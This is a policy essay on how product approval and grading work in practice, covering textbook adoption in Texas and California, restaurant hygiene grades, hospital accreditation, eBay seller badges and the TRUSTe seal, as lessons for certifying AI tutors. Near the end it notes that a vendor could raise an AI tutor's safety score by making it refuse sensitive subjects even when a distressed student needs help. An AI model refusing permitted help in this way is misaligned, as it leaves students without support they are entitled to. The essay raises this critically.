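Publishers disputed Texas's influence over national textbooks in 2010, when changes to the state's social studies curriculum caused a national outcry. In The Texas Tribune's *The Textbook Myth*, Jay Diskey of the Association of American Publishers called Texas's dominance an "urban myth". Diskey accepted that large states had influenced textbooks when publishers printed a single national edition. But since the mid-1990s, each state had developed its own curriculum standards and tests, and new printing technology had made special editions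 cheaper. David Anderson, an industry lobbyist, said publishers now started with a core national text and edited it for each state.

This 2010 reply does not fit easily with what publishers were saying in 2002, well after the mid-1990s. Customising may have become affordable in between, but publishers also had a commercial reason to reassure buyers in other states. Even if they were right, customised editions share a core text, so a topic that publishers omit from the core to avoid trouble in Texas will be missing elsewhere too. Texas's national influence probably did decline, but measuring the decline would require comparing editions of the same book sold in different states. The three large states remain important customers, accounting for about a quarter of publishers' school revenue in the year to March 2021, according to the APM Research Lab.

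### Writing for the checklist

Textbook adoption is probably the best historical example of checklist compliance. The Fordham Institute cites a study from the early 1980s in which reviewers had to rate each book on about seventy criteria. Nobody could do that carefully for a tall stack of thousand-page books, so reviewers looked for required topics in the index, ran computer searches for keywords from the curriculum, and flipped through the pages to see whether they looked attractive. The textbook critic Harriet Tyson-Bernstein pointed out that, by word count, a book that used "mitosis" four times in two pages would beat one that explained mitosis well but used the word only twice.

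Publishers responded with what Dolores Durkin of the University of Illinois called "mentioning", prose that moves from fact to fact without explaining any of them. One book told students that Aristotle had studied 150 city-states and put his conclusions in *The Politics*, but not what they were. Publishers also drew up long charts showing where a book touched on each item in a state's curriculum. A textbook editor writing for Edutopia described colleagues spending hundreds of hours deciding whether a book could "arguably be said to support each objective". Reviewers could check coverage quickly but not the quality of an explanation, so publishers put their effort into coverage, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided effort would predict.

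The same thing happened with California's social content standards, which date from 1976. When campaigners called a reading series from the publisher Holt sexist, its editors rewrote stories to change the main character's sex. An editor reported in a memo that one volume had 146 female and 146 male characters, not counting animals. At hearings in Texas in 1980, members of the National Organization for Women counted the animals too and found twice as many males as females. The memo is unusually direct evidence because it records a seller measuring its own product against a reviewer's criterion.

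The standards may still have done some good. The Fordham Institute, which wants California to abolish them, accepts that in the early years they forced publishers to remove racist and sexist stereotypes. Reviewers can spot an offensive stereotype almost as easily as a missing keyword, and in that case what they checked for was close to what they cared about.

The best-known account of a textbook review going wrong is *Judging Books by Their Covers* (Feynman, 1999), a chapter reprinted from the physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 memoir. Feynman joined California's curriculum commission in 1964 to help choose math books. Other members gave copies to teachers and administrators in their districts and averaged the ratings they received. One publisher missed the deadline and sent a book of blank pages. Six of the ten commissioners reported a rating for it anyway, and its average was slightly higher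 than those of the two finished books in the same set. Feynman thought each busy reader had assumed that one careless rating would make no difference because many others were reading the book.

This is one witness's recollection from about twenty years later, and Feynman had become a fierce critic of the process. Some details differ from those in his article from the time, *New Textbooks for the "New" Mathematics* (Feynman, 1965), which puts the weight of the submitted books at 500 pounds, while the memoir says 300. The blank book incident is also evidence of one commission's method, not of how often reviewers elsewhere rated books unread. The 1965 article makes a less famous point that applies to any approved list, which is that reviewers can choose only from what sellers submit. Publishers had submitted few really good books. The commission tried to make up for their faults by recommending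 supplementary books, but California's budget didn't cover most of them.

No adoption state required evidence that a book helped students learn, according to the Fordham Institute. At a California hearing in 2001, teachers praised their results with one math program, and the commission's chair interrupted to say that test scores were not among the criteria. Florida had gone further in 2000 by barring districts from piloting a book during the 18 months before the state's decision. But districts don't always pilot books when they can. In a survey described in EdReports' *Beyond Selection* (2025), only 60% of district leaders said they piloted a curriculum before adopting it. EdReports reviews teaching materials, so it has an interest in showing that districts need help.

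### Did adoption create the big publishers?

By 2004 four companies (Pearson, McGraw-Hill, Reed Elsevier and Houghton Mifflin) sold roughly 70% of American school textbooks. The Fordham Institute calls them a "cartel" and blames state adoption. High market shares alone do not show collusion, but it is reasonable to argue that adoption rules favoured large companies. Many states required each publisher to post a performance bond, a financial guarantee that it would deliver the books. Publishers also had to stock state warehouses, known as depositories, and give out many free samples. Texas gave them credit for producing extra materials and required Spanish editions that few districts bought. Much of this was a fixed cost of getting listed, which burdened small publishers most.

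Large publishers could also afford to give away more. Newspaper reporting in Georgia found that Macmillan/McGraw-Hill gave at least $1.7 million in free materials to one district with 98,000 students between 1997 and 2002. State rules required publishers to charge every school the same price, but smaller and generally poorer districts paid in full.

Some of these burdens existed without a state list. Watt reports that 29 states required bonds from publishers in the mid-1920s, when only 25 had state adoption, so at least four required bonds while leaving the choice of books to counties or districts. Rule changes could also help entrants. According to The Center for Education Reform, some smaller publishers got on California's list for the first time when the state rewrote its curriculum standards and revised the list in the 1990s.

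The timing of the concentration also points to other causes. Education Week's *The Textbook-Market Shakeup Continues* (1990) reported that mergers and buyouts over the previous few years had halved the number of publishers producing major series in key subjects. An official at the publishers' association estimated that six or seven firms were competing, down from 10 or 12. Macmillan combined its school business with McGraw-Hill's and bought a third publisher, Merrill. Time sold the textbook publisher Scott, Foresman after merging with Warner and deciding to concentrate on entertainment. Harcourt Brace Jovanovich took on $2.5 billion in debt to fight off a takeover by the British publisher Robert Maxwell. These were decisions about corporate strategy and finance. States had run lists for about a century by then, and slightly fewer states had adoption in the 1980s than in the 1920s, so adoption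 alone can't explain why so many publishers merged within a few years.

Adoption could still have made mergers more attractive, because a merged company could spread the cost of bonds, samples and sales staff over more books. It may also have kept new publishers from replacing those that disappeared. The mergers reduced California's choices. Macmillan and McGraw-Hill had each published social studies books, but a state official expected the combined company to submit only one series.

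A better test would compare the large publishers' market shares in states with and without lists. The closest is a 1987 study of reading textbooks that Watt summarises. It surveyed 550 elementary school principals, split evenly between the two kinds of state, and 303 replied. The titles that schools used most did not differ significantly between the two groups of states. State lists may have made little difference to what schools bought, in which case the same publishers would have dominated anyway. Or publishers may have designed their books for the large adoption states and sold them everywhere, so that schools in states without lists ended up with the same titles. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

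Lobbying suggests that both established publishers and companies trying to enter the market thought the lists helped established publishers. Diane Ravitch, an education historian, writes in an introduction to the Fordham Institute report that the publishers' association worked to block attempts to weaken state adoption. When Texas considered letting districts buy unlisted materials in 2011, many sellers of educational technology pushed for the change. A publishers' lobbyist told Gewertz (2015), in *States Ceding Power Over Classroom Materials*, that far more of these sellers had lobbied for this bill than for any other recent schools legislation.

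### The Fordham report and state test scores

Much of what people repeat about textbook adoption comes from the Fordham report, a work of advocacy whose stated goal is to end state adoption. The American Legislative Exchange Council, an organisation of state legislators, helped promote the report to lawmakers. Ravitch was a Fordham trustee, and many of the examples come from Ravitch's own book. The foreword also thanks the former chief executive of Saxon, a math publisher, for helping explain the industry, and the report then presents Saxon as a good publisher that adoption states treated badly. None of this makes the examples false, but Fordham had reason to look for failures. Some of the evidence also has little to do with adoption. Expert panels found serious faults in science and history textbooks, but schools in open territories were using many of those books too.

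According to the report, 11 of the 15 states with the lowest fourth-grade math scores on the 2003 National Assessment of Educational Progress were adoption states. If adoption states had been spread evenly through the ranking, about six would have been in the bottom 15.

The difference is real, but it does not show that adoption lowered scores. Most adoption states are in the South and West because the practice took hold there a century earlier. Many southern states are also poorer than the northern states at the top of the ranking, and poverty affects test scores whatever books a school buys. The Fordham Institute concedes that adoption "may not account for low scores" but adds that "it obviously doesn't lead to high scores". The scores don't show that either, because the same states might have scored even lower without their lists. Virginia and North Carolina kept lists and scored consistently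 well. Arizona had gradually given up its list by the early 1990s but still scored consistently low a decade later. The report's explanation is that the state had "some history" with adoption.

A useful study would compare similar schools that used different books, or the same state before and after it changed its rules. The section on measured effects covers studies from Texas and California that come closer to this design.

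### The case for state review

The strongest measured benefit of state adoption is lower prices. In the 1987 survey, schools in adoption states paid significantly less for the same reading book. Many states' contracts barred publishers from charging more than they charged elsewhere, and a state that buys for every school has more bargaining power than a single district.

A state can also waste its bargaining power. Feynman recalled that California's commission ordinarily chose books without looking at the cost, so publishers had no reason to cut prices. They competed by trying to impress the commissioners, taking them to lunch and sending Feynman a leather briefcase and dried fruit. Once, when the commission couldn't decide between two books, the state board agreed to take the cheaper one. A question about delivery dates then reopened the bidding, the two publishers undercut each other, and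 the state saved $2 million.

In 2000, Texas used its bargaining power to change textbook content. State officials had told publishers that at least 51% of the words in certain first-grade reading passages had to be words children could sound out from the letters they had learned. The board later raised the figure to 80%, and the publishers added passages to meet it at no extra charge, the House Research Organization reports. The episode also shows why a powerful certifier can worry sellers, since the board changed the requirement after publishers had written their books. Critics of the board argued that late changes were especially unfair to small publishers and said that only about five large ones could still afford to compete in Texas.

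Supporters of state review also argued that it catches errors. They told the Texas researchers that publishers agreed that corrections from the public had improved science books. Evidence from California suggests that reviewers missed many errors, though. According to The Center for Education Reform, one witness found 30 errors in 100 pages of a Holt science book, and the official panel had caught only three of them. California approved Holt's submission anyway. Some commissioners said privately that the books already in schools were so bad that any improvement justified approval. Penalties for errors were also small. Texas fined publishers a total of $60,000 in autumn 1998, about $1 for every $8,000 in its textbook budget.

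Public hearings drew a narrow set of volunteers, and in Texas most of those who came each year were there to object. Heard (1982) reported in *Texas Board May Hear Dissent In Textbook-Selection Process* that the state had only just begun to accept written replies from people defending the books and still did not let them testify. Mel and Norma Gabler, a conservative couple, submitted long lists of objections for decades. The textbook committee ignored many of them, but at the Gablers' urging it told one publisher to remove the New Deal from a timeline of American history. Hearings can expose real mistakes, but they also give the most persistent critics influence over books that other people's children will read.

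For small districts, the main argument for a state list is that someone has to review the textbooks. The superintendent of schools in Cleveland, Texas, which had 2,900 students, told Diegmueller that without a state list the district would have to hire a full-time reviewer. Caroline Cody, a professor of educational leadership, warned in the same article that districts choosing alone would take short cuts and deal with "people you know" and "products you know". If she is right, abolishing a list could help incumbents as well.

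### From binding lists to advisory ones

By 2015 most of the large lists were no longer binding. Gewertz reported that the publishers' association counted 19 adoption states, down from 22 a few years earlier. Texas began letting districts spend state money on unlisted materials in 2011, and California followed in 2012. A 2013 Florida law let districts set up their own reviews. Arkansas stopped reviewing materials altogether that year, and Indiana had already stopped for every subject except reading.

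One reason was the recession, which left states with less textbook money to offer and so less leverage over how districts spent it. Many districts had also long wanted more freedom to choose. Another reason, closer to the problem with AI products, was that publishers updated digital materials so often that state review panels struggled to keep up.

The lists seem to have remained influential after buyers could ignore them. An official in Texas said that the vast majority of districts still bought some materials from the list, and that publishers were submitting more products than before the change. Florida officials knew of no district that had bypassed their list completely. Long Beach, California, which had 85,000 students, considered a wider range of books but chose only listed ones. The Millard district in Utah, with 2,900 students, preferred the state list because it lacked the staff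 to review books itself. This evidence comes from officials' accounts, not sales figures.

Along with its list of approved products, Texas published the percentage of its curriculum standards that each one covered, from 50% to 100%. This made the list more useful because districts could compare approved products, and the Texas official believed it was why they kept using the list. However, they could compare products only on coverage, which publishers can inflate by mentioning topics without teaching them in depth.

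Both states were changing their approach again by 2025. According to UnboundEd's *California and Texas* (2025), Texas had recently overhauled its whole review process, leaving publishers less certain about how it would review and approve their products. Texas had also begun producing its own curriculum in subjects such as English and math, so publishers there must now seek approval from a direct competitor. Neither Strausz's bribed certifier nor the old textbook boards had this conflict of interest, and publishers have reason to watch how the state grades its own materials.

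In May 2025, California was preparing to adopt new math materials that November, more than ten years after its last round. The pandemic and a dispute over the new curriculum framework, which the state board approved in 2023, had delayed the process. Thirteen districts had recently bought new math materials without waiting. Jeff Livingston, a former McGraw-Hill executive who now runs a market research group, said these were districts with large sources of revenue. Most others were waiting to see the state's list, though state law had let them buy what they liked since 2012. Livingston called a place on the list "vital" for publishers now that federal stimulus money had run out.

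### What this history can establish

Surviving accounts probably overstate how often reviews went wrong, because people tend to record scandals more than uneventful reviews. The effect of the lists is also hard to separate from that of the mergers, the new state standards and the arrival of digital materials, which all changed the market while the lists were in force.

Researchers could use the reforms of 2011 to 2013 to get better evidence by checking whether small publishers gained sales in Texas, California and Arkansas after the rules loosened, compared with states that kept their rules. They would need to know which books schools were using, and states often don't collect that information. In 2018, Brookings published a call for better data by a researcher who had gathered records on textbook adoption in the five largest states.

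Textbooks were also easier to review than AI tutors. Anyone with a copy of the Holt science book could find the errors the panel had missed, and every copy of that edition had the same errors. An AI tutor may answer two students differently on the same day, and critics will have no public copy of either conversation to check.

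## Measured effects of approval and published grades on quality

The history of textbook adoption shows how publishers and officials behaved, but not whether children learned more from approved books. Answering that question requires comparing schools that used approved books with similar schools that didn't. Governments almost never grant approval at random, so researchers often use a method called difference-in-differences.

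Suppose average test scores rise from 60 to 66 in districts that buy an approved book, and from 62 to 67 in districts that don't. The second group gained 5 points without the book, so 5 of the first group's 6 points probably had some other cause, and the book's estimated effect is the remaining point. Comparing each group with its own past removes lasting differences between the groups, such as family income, and comparing the two changes removes anything that affected everyone, such as an easier test.

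The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without approval, so it can't remove the effect of an event that hit only one group at about the time of approval. The best-known study of published grades had problems because this assumption was wrong.

### Approved textbooks in Texas

Texas offered unusually good conditions for a comparison. The state introduced new social studies standards in 2011 but didn't publish a list of matching books until November 2014, and schools first used those books in 2015–16. No district had an approved book for the first four years, and some did afterward, while the standards and the content of the state test stayed the same.

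A team of German and American education researchers used state purchasing records to identify 392 districts that bought an approved eighth-grade book and 206 that never did. They compared the districts' average scores on the state's social studies test from 2011–12 to 2018–19. They estimated that buying an approved book changed scores by −0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.09.

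Those figures are relative to the spread of district averages, which is only 20% to 30% as wide as the spread of individual students' scores. On the student scale, which most education studies use, the interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.03 at its widest. Even the top of that range would move a median student only from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The researchers concluded that this would be a very small return on the time and money that publishers, officials and districts spend on adoption.

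The result is more informative because approval in Texas measured how much of the state standards a book covered, and students were tested on the same standards. If better coverage were enough to improve learning, the improvement should have shown up on this test. Critics of textbooks complained of "mentioning", which would produce this kind of result.

The main weakness is that the comparison doesn't show what students in the other districts used instead, or how closely teachers followed the new books. If the alternatives were about as good, being on the list may have meant that a book was decent, but not that it was better than the others. The districts that bought no approved book were also smaller and had about four times the share of charter schools. The two groups showed no significant sign of diverging before 2015, but the year-by-year estimates were imprecise.

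### Differences among approved books

A pass/fail list treats every approved product as equal. *Mathematics Curriculum Effects on Student Achievement in California* (Koedel, Li and colleagues, 2016) compared the effects of the four math books that California elementary schools most often adopted in 2008 and 2009. The study matched schools of similar size, student background and past scores, then followed their results. Third graders whose schools used Houghton Mifflin's *California Math* scored 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations higher than those whose schools used the other three books, which would move a median student to about the 52nd or 53rd percentile.

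Two members of the team summarised the work for Brookings and gave the sample as 1,878 schools. They noted that textbooks tend to cost about the same, so a district could have had this gain at no extra cost. Districts could not tell from the state's list which book would provide it. The researchers also checked math scores from before the books arrived, where there should be no effect, and English scores, where any effect should be small. They found no significant effect in either, which makes it less likely that better schools had chosen the better book.

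How they identified the winner is easier to criticise. They had planned to compare the books in pairs, but after seeing that *California Math* looked strongest, they tested it against the other three combined. Blazar, Heller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning by the Book* that choosing a book from a first look at the results can favour one that came top by luck, and that the later checks might not expose the mistake.

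Blazar and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using data from more than 6,000 schools in six states. They tested whether fourth and fifth graders' progress over a year, adjusted for their earlier scores and backgrounds, differed among the 15 most widely used math books. Across five of the states, they estimated that the true spread between books was zero. In California the spread was 0.027 standard deviations, so a book near the top of the range would beat an average one by about 0.05 standard deviations. But books that did well in California did not tend to do well elsewhere.

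Both sets of results show gaps of roughly 0.05 in California. They differ mainly on whether a district in another state could expect the same benefit. Blazar and colleagues could also have missed small differences. In their simulations, the method usually detected a book that was better by 0.05 if the book had a reasonable market share, but usually missed an advantage of 0.03 or less. The method also assumes that schools choosing different books didn't differ in ways the data left out.

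The differences may be small because publishers were by then all writing for the Common Core, a shared set of math and English standards that all six states had adopted. In California, Blazar and colleagues estimated a larger spread among older editions than among those written for the Common Core (0.042 against 0.022), although the gap could be due to chance. If books became more alike because they all had to meet one standard, that would fit the theory that products cluster at the pass mark.

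Teachers may also have reduced the differences by using other materials. In a survey that accompanied the study, 93% said they used the official book in more than half their lessons, but only 7% used it exclusively. Blazar, Heller and colleagues (2020) found somewhat more variation among schools with more exposure to a given book in the final version of the work, *Curriculum Reform in The Common Core Era*, but the differences were still small. They concluded that a new textbook was unlikely to be a "silver bullet" on its own.

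Effects were larger in a randomised trial described by Blazar and colleagues, in which researchers assigned one of four math books to each of 111 schools. Second graders using Saxon, a highly scripted program, scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those using the weakest book. This gives some support to the Fordham Institute's complaint that adoption states had treated a good publisher badly. But Saxon was among the weaker books in a study of Indiana schools, and only 2.5% of the districts invited to join the trial did so. The best book for those districts may not be the best for others, in which case a single statewide ranking would be misleading.

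Expert ratings didn't reliably identify the better books either. Blazar and colleagues checked whether students learned more from the books that EdReports rated highly. Some versions of the analysis showed an advantage of 0.02 standard deviations, but others did not.

Evidence on results is also slow to arrive. Education Week (2017) reported that the winning book was no longer on sale in California by the time the findings there came out.

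### How districts use a list

A hidden difference between approved products matters only if buyers would act on it. For *The Formalized Processes Districts Use to Evaluate Mathematics Textbooks* (2019), Polikoff, Campbell and colleagues interviewed leaders in 34 California districts between autumn 2015 and spring 2017, soon after the state had published a list of recommended math books. Although the list was advisory, most districts bought from it. The chief academic officer of the largest district had told staff to consider only books on the list. Another leader said developing an alternative that met the state's requirements would take an "astronomical" amount of time.

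Districts didn't necessarily trust the list. Five leaders said the state had set the bar too low, and one who had taken part in the state's review called it "more like a checklist". Most districts therefore rechecked the books against the standards themselves, although a central review is supposed to save them that work.

Districts usually cut the list to two or three books based on easily visible features, such as a digital version or support for children learning English. Teachers then generally voted on the final choice. Only five of the 34 districts had considered EdReports reviews, and none reported using, or even knowing of, any evidence about a book's effect on achievement. A publisher could expect little reward for a better book unless a busy committee could see the improvement.

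About 70% of the districts that Polikoff and colleagues approached did not take part, and those that did may have been more interested in curriculum than most. The leaders were also describing their own work, so they had some reason to make the process sound thorough.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Letter grades could give sellers a reason to do better than the minimum, especially if customers see the grades when choosing. In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards that display restaurants' hygiene inspection grades. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie published an influential study of the cards in 2003. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) summarises the study's main findings: inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by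 20% relative to the rest of California.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since introduced restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the finding on illness in 61% of the local debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

Ho and colleagues began to doubt that finding while designing a trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle, where hospital admissions for foodborne illness were so few and erratic that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. To understand why a fall had been easy to detect in Los Angeles, they extended the original five years of hospital data to 26 and collected records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law.

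The longer records showed that one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had struck the south of the state a few years before grading began. Contamination at one large egg ranch appears to have been the major cause. Cases then fell across the region as egg producers adopted stricter safety measures. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Orange County |
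|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Between 1997 and 1999, the rate fell by 8.2 in Los Angeles and by 9.3 in Orange County. A difference-in-differences comparison of the two would therefore show no reduction from grading. The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which was not recovering from such an outbreak.

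Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if they had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its grading policy that year, but the method still produced an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. They also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed that admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. Correcting this alone still left a fall of about 18% where grade cards were mandatory. When they also used the other southern counties as the comparison, the estimated effect was zero.

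Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a reply with the same main title, accept that the decline isn't significant when they compare Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that grading in Los Angeles may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, for example if restaurant chains raised their standards across the region. But the outbreak is the more convincing explanation. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found nothing significant, and cases were already falling before 1998. For spillovers to explain the results, grading would also have had to help Orange County more than Los Angeles in its first year.

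This doesn't prove that grades have no effect on illness. The margin of error around the corrected estimate runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so the true effect could easily be a 10% reduction. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged that the improved designs couldn't reliably detect even substantial effects.

### What grades add to a pass/fail result

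Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the other two Los Angeles findings, on inspection scores and customers' behaviour. *Digitizing Disclosure* provides separate evidence that customers respond to scores. The researchers worked with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions fell 12% at low-scoring restaurants compared with others. Adding a prominent alert for the low-scoring restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

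These restaurants probably did become cleaner, at least in ways that inspectors notice, but that does not necessarily mean fewer customers fell ill. Although the study measured intentions to buy rather than actual visits, it suggests that presentation matters, since the alert had an effect beyond that of the score already on the page.

Scores can also rise because inspectors become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, notes some evidence of this in Los Angeles. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious problems in how officials designed and ran grading, including grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring between inspectors in New York. If nearly every restaurant gets an A, customers learn little more from a letter grade than from a pass. If the grade depends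 on which inspector visits, customers may choose a dirtier restaurant over a cleaner one.

Published results can also change whom a seller serves. Ho and colleagues cite a study that concluded that report cards on heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A surgeon can lower their mortality rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest people. The maker of an AI tutor could similarly raise its published safety score by having the tutor refuse to discuss any sensitive subject, even when a distressed student needs help.

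A graded list has a clear advantage over a pass/fail one only if the grade measures something that buyers care about and sellers can't easily fake. The coverage percentages on the Texas textbook list didn't meet that condition. For an AI tutor, scores from unannounced tests would be more useful than a grade for the quality of its paperwork. The certifier would also have to penalise needless refusals, because otherwise the product that looks safest might be one that refuses too much to be useful.

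### Private accreditation of hospitals

Hospitals allow a comparison between seller-pays and public review. To receive payment from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, a hospital must show that it meets federal standards. It can pay a private accreditor, such as the Joint Commission, to review it or have a state agency inspect it.

*Association between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected, using records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients. For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, against 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals. This difference didn't meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Death rates for six types of surgery were the same in both groups, at 2.4%. Readmissions for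 the medical conditions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated their experience there slightly worse.

A difference of 0.4 percentage points would mean four fewer deaths per thousand patients, a worthwhile benefit if accreditation caused it. The study can't establish that it did, because it didn't observe hospitals before and after accreditation, and those that choose state inspection tend to be smaller and more rural. The study adjusted for such differences but may not have captured all of them.

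The study suggests that hiring a private accreditor brings little or no extra benefit over a public inspection. A state choosing between its own reviewers and private audits for AI products would want the same comparison. The study doesn't show that approval is useless, because every hospital in it had to pass some form of review.

### A stricter badge on eBay

Certifiers also have to decide how high to set the pass mark. In 2009 the online marketplace eBay replaced its badge for good sellers with one that was harder to earn, and far fewer sellers qualified. *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi, Spagnolo and Tadelis, 2018) covers hundreds of product categories and compares changes in the entry of new sellers between categories that lost a large share of their badges and those that lost a much smaller share.

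More new sellers entered the categories where badges had become scarcer, and their quality varied more, with more very good sellers and more poor ones. A simple example shows how a higher standard can attract entrants. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers judge each seller by the average quality of its group.

| Pass mark | Average quality with badge | Average quality without badge |
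|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Raising the mark improves both averages even though no seller has changed. Sellers between 0.5 and 0.8 lose their badges and join the group without one, which raises that group's reputation. New sellers benefit from this because they have to start without a badge. The best entrants can now earn a more valuable badge, and the worst are grouped with better sellers. The sellers in the middle lose, because buyers used to treat them as worth 0.75 and now treat them as worth 0.40.

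This helps entrants only if buyers can still choose sellers without a badge. If the list were binding, a higher pass mark would shut out sellers who missed it. A stricter AI list could also cost sellers more, whereas eBay's badge cost them little extra. eBay calculated who qualified from sales records and customer feedback it already held, so new sellers didn't have to pay for an audit before making their first sale.

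The study's main weakness is that categories differ in other ways, which might have attracted sellers to the ones that lost the most badges. eBay also had far better information about quality than most certifiers do, because its buyers usually know within days whether an item has arrived and matches its description.

### How closely these markets resemble AI products

Approval and grades had their clearest effects where the certifier kept measuring how sellers performed and customers could act on the results, as on eBay and Yelp. The evidence is weakest for textbooks, which reviewers checked once and on paper. Part of this contrast may come from what researchers measured, because an inspection score or the number of new sellers is easier to change than a child's test results, which depend on much besides the book.

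Schoolbooks are the closest match for AI tutors in one respect, because the same districts buy both, often with the same few staff. Districts that chose math books by their visible features will probably choose AI products in a similar way unless someone gives them better information. But a teacher can skip a bad textbook chapter or explain it differently, while an AI tutor often answers students with no adult reading along. Differences between approved tutors could therefore matter more than differences between approved books, so the small effects in the textbook studies aren't a reason to ignore them.

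Restaurants are a better guide to rare harms. Suppose one student in 100,000 is seriously harmed each year because of an AI tutor, and a list would prevent a fifth of these cases. In a state with a million students, cases would fall from about 10 a year to 8. Chance alone commonly moves a count of 10 up or down by three, so a researcher could track cases for several years and still not know whether the list had worked. One bad model update could also produce a cluster of cases, as the contaminated eggs did in California.

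Spillovers are more likely with software than with restaurants. A company that fixes its tutor to pass one state's review will probably sell the same version everywhere, because maintaining two versions costs more. Students in states without a list would also benefit, so comparing states would show no effect even if the list had worked. Researchers could instead compare reviewed products with similar unreviewed ones, before and after the review, although the companies that apply may already be the more careful ones.

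Researchers studying AI products have an advantage over those who studied Los Angeles restaurants in 1998, because AI products can keep a record of every conversation. A district that owns its chat logs, as Allentown does, could have reviewers read a random sample from before and after approval and count the unsafe answers, including those that led to no reported harm. Unsafe answers are much more common than hospital admissions or deaths, so a study would need far fewer students to detect a change. The district would have to protect students' privacy and start collecting the logs before the list took effect.

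## Independent tests of products with private certification marks

Researchers have tested and compared certified and uncertified products in two markets, websites and school apps. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI products, so these tests of older marks are the closest evidence available. They are also relevant to public rules that rely on private marks, such as ExcelinEd's proposed SOC 2 requirement.

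### The TRUSTe privacy seal

In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a private certifier. eBay put it on the page where new members registered. To use the seal, a site paid up to $7,999 a year, disclosed how it collected and used personal information, and agreed to take part in TRUSTe's complaints process. Sites largely assessed themselves. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

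In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, the economist Edelman (2009) examined how certified sites treated their visitors. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated safety checks on websites. Its software gave a different email address to each form it found, to trace junk mail to the site responsible. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. Edelman matched these ratings with TRUSTe's member list for about half a million of the most visited websites.

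SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of the other sites. The gap remained after Edelman adjusted for each site's popularity and type of address. Certified sites also tended to be more complex, which gives an automated tester more places to find problems. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or email forms, the estimated effect shrank by between a third and a half but was still statistically significant.

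Some certified sites were notorious. Direct Revenue made advertising software that was known for installing itself without consent and sometimes disguised itself as a printer driver. MaxMoolah offered "free" gifts, and a test email address used to sign up received 485 emails a week.

This behaviour did not necessarily break TRUSTe's rules, which set no limit on email and did not cover software downloads, so the study can't show whether TRUSTe applied its criteria properly. It still shows that the seal was a poor guide to what most visitors cared about. A school could make a similar mistake by taking a data security certificate as a sign that an AI tutor gives safe answers.

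Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006), replying to an earlier version of the study, objected that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating sites as untrustworthy. But SiteAdvisor rated the uncertified sites too, so if it was too harsh in general, that would have raised the percentages for both certified and uncertified sites.

### Selection of worse sites and the effect of review

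TRUSTe also replied that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims are consistent with Edelman's finding. For example, if 8% of applicants were untrustworthy, TRUSTe could have reduced this to 5.4% among certified sites by rejecting some applicants and reforming others. Certified sites would still have been worse than average because worse sites were more likely to apply.

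Edelman's main comparison covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the review achieved anything. A visitor has reason to be wary of the seal either way, but a government thinking of requiring a mark needs to know whether review improves products. Finding out would require testing the same sites before they applied and after they passed.

Old membership lists suggest that the seal increasingly attracted worse sites. Edelman found that 1.8% of TRUSTe's members in January 2000 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman's explanation is that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could exploit until users noticed the change. However, Edelman judged past members by their behaviour at the time of the study. If SiteAdvisor had no ratings for dishonest sites that had since closed, the percentages for earlier years would be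 too low.

TRUSTe said two of the four sites that Edelman singled out had left its programme and that it had listed a third, FunWebProducts, by mistake. Edelman responded in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* by naming six near-identical sites that had apparently been on the member list too. Even if all seven were among the 50 bad sites, removing them would lower the share of certified sites that were bad only to 4.7%. At least some of the wrongly listed sites had been on TRUSTe's public list for at least 17 months.

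The two sides also disagreed about enforcement. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe said complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public termination of Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later sued. Edelman said TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it, although the company sold the details of 7.2 million users in breach of its own privacy policy.

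### A stricter seal

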